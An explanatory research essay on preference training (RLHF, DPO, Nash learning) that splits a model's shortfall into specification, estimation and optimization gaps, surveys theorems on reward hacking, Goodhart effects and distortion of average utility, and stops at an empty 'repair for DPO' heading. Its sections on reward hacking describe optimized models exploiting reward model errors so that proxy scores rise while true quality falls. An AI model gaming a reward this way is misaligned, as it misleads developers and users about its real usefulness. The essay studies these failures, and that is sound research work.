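# Research priorities in preference training: better optimizers or better objectives

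## How preference training works and the three ways it can fall short

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By then the model has learned to continue text from the internet and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote for it. People or other AI models then compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through preference training.

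Developers rely on comparisons because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. People are also more consistent when comparing answers than when rating them on a scale.

The resulting model then depends on the preference objective, which is the quantity that training maximizes, and the optimizer, which is the algorithm that turns this objective into a trained model. Developers infer the objective from the comparisons. A model may be disappointing because of a bad objective, a bad optimizer or both, and work on one may not improve the other. Researchers disagree about which deserves more of their time.

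### From one comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

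The comparison yields only a prompt, two answers and a choice. GPT-4's answer was the correct one, but it was also longer, more courteous and more hedged, and a single choice cannot show which of these qualities influenced the rater.

To get from choices to something an algorithm can maximize, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The model assumes that every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

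$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer. Rewards of 12 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The formula also allows for disagreement among raters. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

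Nobody observes the rewards themselves. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to supply them. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the whole set of comparisons. With scores of 2 and 0.5 the presidential example contributes 0.20 to this loss. If the reward model had the scores the wrong way round, it would contribute 1.70. One pair teaches very little, so the method needs many. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They were candid about what this produces: a model that follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers,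 and not human values at large.

### Maximizing the reward on a leash

The next step is to train the language model to produce answers with the highest possible score. This score is a proxy reward for the true reward, which is the quality people care about. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, and optimizing the language model strongly for high scores may lead it to produce other kinds, for which the scores are unreliable. Further optimization can then raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls, an effect known as overoptimization.

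The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$'s distribution of answers has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$'s, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps answers varied, it keeps the model in the range where the reward model is valid, and in tasks where raters judged only style, it kept the text coherent and on topic. The second reason is now the standard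 one. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty as the part of the usual objective that guards against a policy exploiting the reward model's errors.

The objective has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

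Suppose the reference model answers Zuma 60% of the time and Ramaphosa 40%, and no other answer is possible. With the rewards above and $\beta = 1$, the best model answers Ramaphosa 75% of the time. That rises to 93% with $\beta = 0.5$ and falls to 52% with $\beta = 3$. Developers can't use the formula directly for real answers, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. They need an algorithm that gets close to the solution without computing $Z(x)$.

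Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, does this by trial and error. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats with fresh answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that limits each step. Once an action's new probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old one, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. Clipping limits how far the model moves from its previous version, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole of training. PPO takes a lot of computation because it needs the reward model, usually another network that estimates expected reward, and a steady supply of newly written answers.

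Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids most of this. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed that the exact solution can be rearranged to recover the reward from the best model, as $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term, which contains the unmanageable $Z(x)$, cancels. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio for Ramaphosa is $\log(0.75/0.40)$, or 0.63, and for Zuma it is $\log(0.25/0.60)$, or about −0.87. The difference is 1.5, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

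DPO therefore puts the log-ratios where the reward model's scores used to be, and trains the language model itself on the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model's log-ratios currently rank in the wrong order. DPO uses no separate reward model and does not sample answers during training. DPO and related methods are called direct alignment algorithms.

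In the ideal case, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same model. Every reward function corresponds to one best model, so finding the model whose log-ratios best explain the raters' choices is equivalent to finding the reward that best explains them and then maximizing it exactly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal case as one with unlimited comparisons, exact optimization, a reward model that can express the true reward and a language model that can express the best policy. Real networks can fail to meet these conditions, a problem that *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) addresses.

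### Where the value goes missing

Let $J$ be a model's true value, which is the true reward of its answers averaged over the prompts users will give it. The loss to explain is the difference in $J$ between the best model the network could have become and the model training produced. Placing two more models between them splits the loss into three parts.

The first of these intermediate models is the exact maximizer of the preference objective with unlimited comparisons. If it falls short of the best model, the objective itself asks for the wrong thing, and the shortfall is the specification gap. The next is the exact maximizer of the objective as estimated from the comparisons that developers really collected. The difference in true value between these two maximizers is the estimation gap. What remains, between the maximizer of the estimated objective and the trained model, is the optimization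 gap. In symbols, with $\pi_\infty$ and $\pi_n$ for the two maximizers:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}) = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - J(\pi_\infty)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_\infty) - J(\pi_n)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_n) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{trained}})}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Two sets of invented scores show how this works.

| Model | True value, case A | True value, case B |
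|---|---|---|
| Best model | 100 | 100 |
| Exact maximizer, unlimited comparisons | 80 | 80 |
| Exact maximizer, actual comparisons | 70 | 55 |
| Trained model | 65 | 65 |

In case A the gaps are 20, 10 and 5. A perfect optimizer would raise the trained model's score from 65 to 70, and an algorithm that only maximizes the same estimated objective more faithfully can't be counted on to gain more than those 5 points. In case B the gaps are 20, 25 and −10. The trained model scores higher than the exact maximizer because the algorithm stopped before it had fully exploited the errors in the estimated reward, so a perfect optimizer would lower the score from 65 to 55. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell the two cases apart, because both score 65.

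This three-way division has a precedent in learning theory. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet divided a trained predictor's error into approximation error (the family of functions is too narrow), estimation error (the examples are finite) and optimization error (the algorithm stopped short of the minimum). They too argued that exact optimization may not be worthwhile, but for a different reason, which is that a rougher algorithm can process more examples in the same computing time. Their division assumes that the loss function is the right measure of success, so it doesn't cover error from a mistaken objective. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), a theory paper, also uses three terms, two for the effects of a finite sample and one for optimization.

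The optimization gap can be negative because it is a difference in true value, unlike the optimization error in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which is measured on the training loss and can never be negative. Shi and colleagues score models by true reward minus the KL penalty, while $J$ leaves the penalty out, so any true value lost because of the penalty belongs to the specification gap. For the same reason, changing $\beta$ counts as a change of objective, even though developers tune it like any other algorithm setting.

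A model trained with DPO is always the exact maximizer for the reward implied by its own log-ratios, so its optimization gap measured against that reward would be zero by construction. It is more useful to compare the model with the exact maximizer for a reward model trained on the same preference comparisons. The optimization gap then includes whatever DPO does differently.

Some methods belong to more than one category. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues had raters keep comparing new answers as the model changed, and periodically retrained the reward model on those comparisons. An algorithm that collects data during training changes the estimated objective as well as maximizing it, so any gain has to be attributed to both.

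### What "fixing the objective" can mean

Calls to fix the objective cover several kinds of work, which act on different gaps.

The most familiar improvement is cleaner labels. Some labelling errors are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong answer. These largely average out over many comparisons, so catching them narrows the estimation gap. Other errors are systematic. If raters favour a confident tone and seldom check facts, the comparisons measure that preference too, and removing it through better instructions or more expert raters narrows the specification gap. Buying more labels from the same raters narrows only the estimation gap, because a million comparisons reproduce their preference for confidence more exactly than ten thousand do. The same raters will also miss the problem when they judge the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test shows only that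 the model fits the raters' judgements, not that those judgements capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues pointed to the related weakness that their raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

A better reward model usually reduces estimation error, because it generalizes more accurately from the comparisons already collected. The exception is when the old network was too small to represent the raters' preferences. That shortfall would remain even with unlimited comparisons, so using a larger network narrows the specification gap.

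How to pool raters' preferences is a question of specification. The standard Bradley-Terry setup assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. The fitted difference in reward is about 0.4, whether every rater is nearly indifferent or the raters form two camps with firm, opposite views. More data cannot fix this, because the model cannot represent the second case. Liu and colleagues start with the choice of target, which could be an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that protects against the worst outcome. Statistical methods can estimate any of these under suitable conditions, but they cannot determine which one developers should aim for.

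The most drastic change is to take the reward from a source other than raters. For code, a developer can run the program and check whether it passes its tests. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, cites early work of this kind. This change also acts on the specification gap. It removes the raters' habits from the reward but opens a new gap wherever the tests miss something the user cares about.

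### How the question of priorities arose

Before 2023, the optimizer was an obvious place to look for improvement because PPO required a lot of compute and was often unstable. DPO then reduced the compute needed to experiment with the algorithm. Anyone with a dataset of comparisons and a modest budget could change the loss and train again, and many researchers did. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the resulting variants by how they use data, whether they learn from fixed or newly generated answers, how they keep the model close to its reference model, and which properties of the model they try to correct, such as a bias towards length.

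Most of this work kept largely the same objective, a single reward inferred from pairwise comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. But some variants in the survey are designed to protect the subgroup of raters that would otherwise do worst, which changes the objective even though the variants are presented as algorithms.

Lambert and Calandra objected early to an assumption behind much of the engineering, that a model is improving as long as its reward goes up. They called the problem "objective mismatch" and noted that reward models had received little study relative to their importance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the question testable by separately varying the comparisons, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts.

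Knowing which gap is largest is not enough to decide where to put effort. In case A the specification gap is four times the optimization gap, but it makes more sense to work on the algorithm if a better one could recover the 5 points within a month and nobody knows how to shrink the specification gap. In case B a better optimizer is not worth any effort until someone has repaired the objective.

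## Proofs about maximizing a wrong reward

In case B, a perfect optimizer would have lowered the model's true value from 65 to 55. To study when this can happen, theorists assume a perfect optimizer and a wrong reward, so any loss they find comes from the objective.

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning in general, where a policy chooses actions and receives rewards. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

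### Proxies that are safe to maximize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can raise a proxy reward with no risk of lowering the true one. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

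Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a step backwards. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 point for each clean room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points and is worth 2.5. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point and is worth 3, so the proxy is hackable. If the kitchen were worth 2, any two rooms would be worth more than any single room, and the same proxy would be unhackable.

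That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. With the kitchen worth 2, always cleaning just the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1, while cleaning just the kitchen nine days out of ten earns fewer points, 0.9 on average, but is worth more, 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy can take any mixture of actions, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which reward everything equally, and ones that rank all policies as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

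Language models choose their tokens at random, so they are closer to the second robot than to the first. The match isn't exact, because the theorem needs a set of policies that can be varied slightly in any direction, and a network with a limited number of parameters can't adjust the probability of every possible text separately. Only some of these restricted sets of policies allow unhackable proxies. Still, Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should test the resulting policy before deploying it instead of trusting the reward.

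A hackable proxy can still have a specification gap of zero. In the house where the kitchen is worth 3, a perfect optimizer cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants most. The definition of hackability counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that training would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that a dishwashing reward would be hackable just because it gave a low score to a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes. They called hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

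*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. Under its definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour is hackable if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For a language model, that means training has left it worse than the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

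### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this principle geometrically. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and usually many dimensions. Every reward function is a direction in this space, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

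In a two-dimensional example, a model's answers vary in accuracy, from 0 to 1, and in confidence of tone, from 0 to 3. The proxy reward is accuracy plus confidence. The true reward is accuracy minus half of confidence, because users dislike a confident tone. Training starts with both at zero and optimizes the proxy reward.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
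| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its ceiling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Confidence reaches its ceiling | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

At first both qualities grow together, and the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from confidence. Once accuracy reaches its limit, only more confidence can raise the proxy further, and the true reward falls. The proxy is equally wrong throughout, but optimizing it lowers the true reward only after accuracy stops improving.

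A developer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy is can stop before the true reward falls, even without knowing what the true reward is. In the example, the two rewards point about 72° apart. If the developer knows only that this angle is no more than 72°, a step cannot lower the true reward if its direction is within 18° of the proxy's, because the two angles then add up to at most 90°. The first stretch follows the proxy's direction exactly. The second is 45° away from it, so the developer should stop at the turn, where the true reward is 0.5.

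A cautious stopping rule can also forgo reward, though. If users had liked confidence, and the true reward were accuracy plus half of confidence, the same rule would have stopped training at 1.5 when 2.5 was available. Karwowski and colleagues derived an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward. It prevented every drop in their experiments but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. So a change to the algorithm can limit the damage from a bad objective, but how much reward it gives up depends on how much the developer knows about the objective's errors.

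They also measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure increases. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states, and made proxies by blending each true reward with an unrelated random one. They then computed near-exact solutions at increasing levels of optimization pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure isn't an estimate for language models, because reward models trained on people's choices don't err at random in this way. It does show that optimizing a wrong reward, even strongly, often doesn't make the true reward fall.

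### How extreme the errors are

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is reliable. Whether it works depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed over the reference model's answers, especially in the tail, which contains the rare answers with very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy and light tails have very different consequences.

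Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion answers. Consider a model that gives one of these answers once in every thousand replies and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. Because the other 999 replies barely change, its KL divergence is only about 0.02 and its average true reward hardly moves. Even rarer answers with even larger errors raise the proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no choice of the penalty weight $\beta$ prevents the problem. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the model is no more useful than before training.

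If the errors follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 1,000 takes a KL divergence of 500,000, so the KL penalty discourages it. Suppose the true reward is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, and independent of the error. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Because the score is the sum of two independent parts, this raises the average true reward and the average error by $1/\beta$ each. Half of the increase in score is therefore error, but the gain in true reward still grows from 1 at $\beta = 1$ to 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed error, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the KL penalty is loosened.

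This calculation depends heavily on the error being independent of the true reward. If the highest-scoring answers owe their scores to a fault, such as invented citations that impress raters, then at the top of the scale the error rises as the true reward falls, and light tails do not protect against this.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in real reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They warned that future sources of reward could be heavier-tailed, since heavy tails are common in other fields. If current reward models do have light tails, the overoptimization that researchers have measured in experiments probably comes from errors that depend on the answer's true quality rather than from heavy tails.

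More optimization of a wrong reward can therefore keep helping indefinitely, help up to a point, or achieve nothing from the start, so there is no theorem that it always hurts. The outcome depends on where the errors are, which a developer can't tell from the proxy reward alone.

### What a single reward does with disagreement

All of these results assume one true reward. When people want different things, a natural substitute is an answer's average utility across users, but the way training combines their choices can itself make the learned reward wrong.

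The standard method fits one Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random answer from the comparison pool. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the fitted model matches each answer's actual average win rate, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

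It also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two in the pool, A gets the higher reward. Now add a copy of B with a typo, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, which averages to 70%. B now gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers from crowded regions, but someone has to decide when two answers count as similar.

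A real reward model has to score every answer with one set of parameters, so fitting some comparisons better can make it get others wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that if the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can put two answers in the wrong order even when every rater prefers the same one.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the results can be for the average user. In their model each user $i$ has a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$. The number $s$ is the sharpness of choice. At $s = 4.6$, a user offered a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst case of

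$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method obtains}}$$

over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method is always as good as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half of the achievable utility. If there is a KL limit, the best achievable utility is the best within that limit. Since the data are unlimited and the optimization is exact, distortion measures a kind of specification gap, though it leaves out whatever the KL limit itself costs.

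Some loss is unavoidable when each user gives one comparison. Take $s = 4.6$ and many candidate answers. About 19% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 81% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority leans only slightly against it, so the votes split evenly. Votes between two other answers also split evenly, because each user values them equally. No algorithm can find the special answer from such data, yet its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other answer is 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't produce ten times as many votes.

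Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about $s/2$ when $s$ is large and 2.34 at $s = 4.6$. Neither a better optimizer nor more comparisons of the same kind can lower this floor.

Asking raters different questions might help. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strong a preference is. Halpern and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is. But the method has to use the fact that the same person made both choices. The standard loss ignores this kind of information and treats the many comparisons from each InstructGPT contractor as unrelated votes. Gölz and colleagues proved that the same lower bound applies to RLHF however many comparisons each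 user gives.

### RLHF, DPO and Nash learning compared

In this setting RLHF and DPO are equivalent, so they share bounds. Without a KL limit, both put all their probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is then at least about $s$ for large $s$, and at most of order $s^2$. At $s = 4.6$ the upper bound is about 5.5. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same kind of reward, so its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

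With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $s$. The proof uses three answers, and the numbers below fit its pattern for $s = 10$.

| Answer | Utility for 9,998 users in 10,000 | Utility for the other 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

C appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B, so the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. Both almost always lose, but B wins very slightly more often because the two people who like it prefer it to C so strongly. The reward model therefore gives B the higher score. The reference model produces A and B about half the time each and practically never produces C. The KL limit of 0.69 is enough to move all the probability from A to B or the reverse, but too little to make C common. RLHF therefore moves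 the probability to B, and users get about a five-hundredth of the average utility that A would have given them.

Nash learning from human feedback uses the same comparisons without reducing them to one score per answer. It first estimates how often people prefer any given answer to any other. It then treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the answer that people prefer. The goal is the equilibrium, a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time. In practice, the model trains against versions of itself. Sometimes a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. No single ranking can represent such a cycle, but this approach can handle it because a policy can mix the three answers.

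Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the unavoidable minimum distortion, about $s/2$, for any reference model, KL limit and choice of comparison pairs. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, so a win rate of at least one half implies a minimum ratio between the two policies' average utilities. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proof has to compare the winning answer with the pool and then the pool with the best answer, so it uses the straight-line bound twice and the factor is squared.

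Nash learning's advantage here comes from its different objective, although researchers often present it as an algorithm. The guarantee also requires training to find the equilibrium, which depends on the optimizer.

### Whether the exponential loss is realistic

The three-answer example depends on an extreme mismatch. If the reference model gave C once in a million answers, the same KL limit would let training raise C to about 7% of answers, and RLHF would do so because C has by far the highest reward. The trained model would then reach close to 90% of the best achievable average utility instead of 0.2%.

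Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues made this point in general in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the fitted rewards before the model trains on them. They found that distortion grows roughly in proportion to $s \times B$ over a representative range of KL penalties, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability in the reference model. If the comparison answers come from the reference model itself, distortion is of order $s$, which matches the floor up to a constant factor.

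| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about $s$ and order $s^2$ | can be exponential in $s$ |
| RLHF with clipped rewards, comparison answers from the reference model | order $s$ | order $s$ |
| Nash learning | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| Floor for any method, one comparison per user | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues let the comparison data differ from the reference model without limit, and left open what happens when the two match. The favourable result needs more than a match on average. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), the theorem assumes that both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the reference model, and that there are unlimited comparisons for fitting the reward. Independence matters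 because Gölz and colleagues showed that when the choice of one answer affects the choice of the other, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can exceed any bound, even for a fixed $s$.

A developer has some control over these conditions. In the PRISM example, the answers came from two different models, so using that comparison to train a third would create a mismatch. Collecting new comparisons of the reference model's own answers would remove it. In the worst case, this change to the data would help far more than a more exact optimizer, which would only move the model to B more completely.

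### From worst cases to actual losses

A good average can hide bad results for particular groups. In an October 2026 paper, Brodkey and colleagues let a model respond differently to users from different groups, which may overlap. Their method learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, matches the $s/2$ bound for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. Responding differently to each group doesn't beat the floor when group membership carries no information about preferences.

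They also tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees. At $s = 4$ the bound is about 2.07, but the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.09. When they made choices perfectly sharp, which makes the bound infinite, the distortion was 1.08. Nash learning, which serves the same mixture of coffees to everyone, scored 1.28 in that test, worse than the 1.12 from picking a coffee at random. It raised average utility across the population but left some groups worse off. In a similar test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the group-based method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

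The difference between 1.08 and infinity is a good reason not to read a distortion bound as a forecast, although four coffees are very different from the open-ended output of a language model. A worst-case proof shows that some population, reward or set of comparisons produces a given loss, but not how common such cases are. A developer therefore can't use it to determine whether a particular model's specification gap is 2 points or 20. To find that out, someone has to measure the true reward separately from the proxy.

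## Proofs about algorithms that miss their own objective

The proofs about wrong rewards assume a perfect optimizer. Other theorists assume correct and unlimited comparisons, and show that the training algorithm still produces the wrong model. Their results are the best theoretical reason to work on optimizers, because cleaner labels could not prevent this failure.

Most of this work concerns DPO. DPO's derivation assumes a tabular model, which can change the probability of any answer without affecting the others. Gopalan (2025) pointed out in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that real language models, with their few billion weights, can't do this.

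### How correct comparisons can lower the reward

Gopalan and colleagues, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in a model that isn't tabular. The model's log-ratios, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, serve as its rewards, and a limited set of weights can produce only some patterns of log-ratios. If the true reward $r^*$ is not among them, DPO settles on the closest reward that the model can express, which is the one that minimizes

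$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_{r}(y \succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times that pair of answers appears in the dataset, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the true and the fitted chance of preferring $y$. If the model could match the true chance for every pair, each term would be zero and the counts wouldn't matter. When it can't, the result depends on which pairs the developers happened to compare most often.

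The example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The model has a single weight $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the answers are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.00. C's probability always lies between those of A and B, so the model can't rank B first without ranking A last.

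Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. The model being trained can match this rate only by raising $\theta$ until $\beta\theta = 1$, which means $\theta = 0.5$ if $\beta = 2$. The probability of B, the best answer, then falls from 33% to 19%, and the expected reward falls to 1.88. Lowering $\theta$ to $-0.5$ instead would have raised the expected reward to 2.20.

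With $\beta = 2$, different datasets lead to quite different models, even though every dataset is correct and unlimited:

| Pair that dominates the comparisons | $\theta$ after DPO | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| A and B | −0.25 | 2.09 |
| B and C | −1 | 2.42 |
| None (all equally common) | −0.21 | 2.08 |

Exactly maximizing the true reward minus the KL penalty gives $\theta \approx -0.33$ and an expected reward of 2.13. When B–C pairs dominate, DPO gets a higher reward only by moving further from the reference model than the penalty justifies. After subtracting the penalty, DPO scores 1.89 and the exact solution scores 2.06. When A–C pairs dominate, the optimization gap is 2.13 − 1.88 = 0.25, even though all the labels are correct.

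DPO can fail this way without an extreme imbalance. If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, it moves the wrong way once A–C pairs make up more than about 65% of the comparisons, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference model starts with all three answers equally likely, so the failure isn't caused by poor coverage of some answers. But the model in the proof is highly simplified, with only one weight, so the proof shows that this failure can happen, not how often it happens in a network with billions of weights.

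### A repair for DPO

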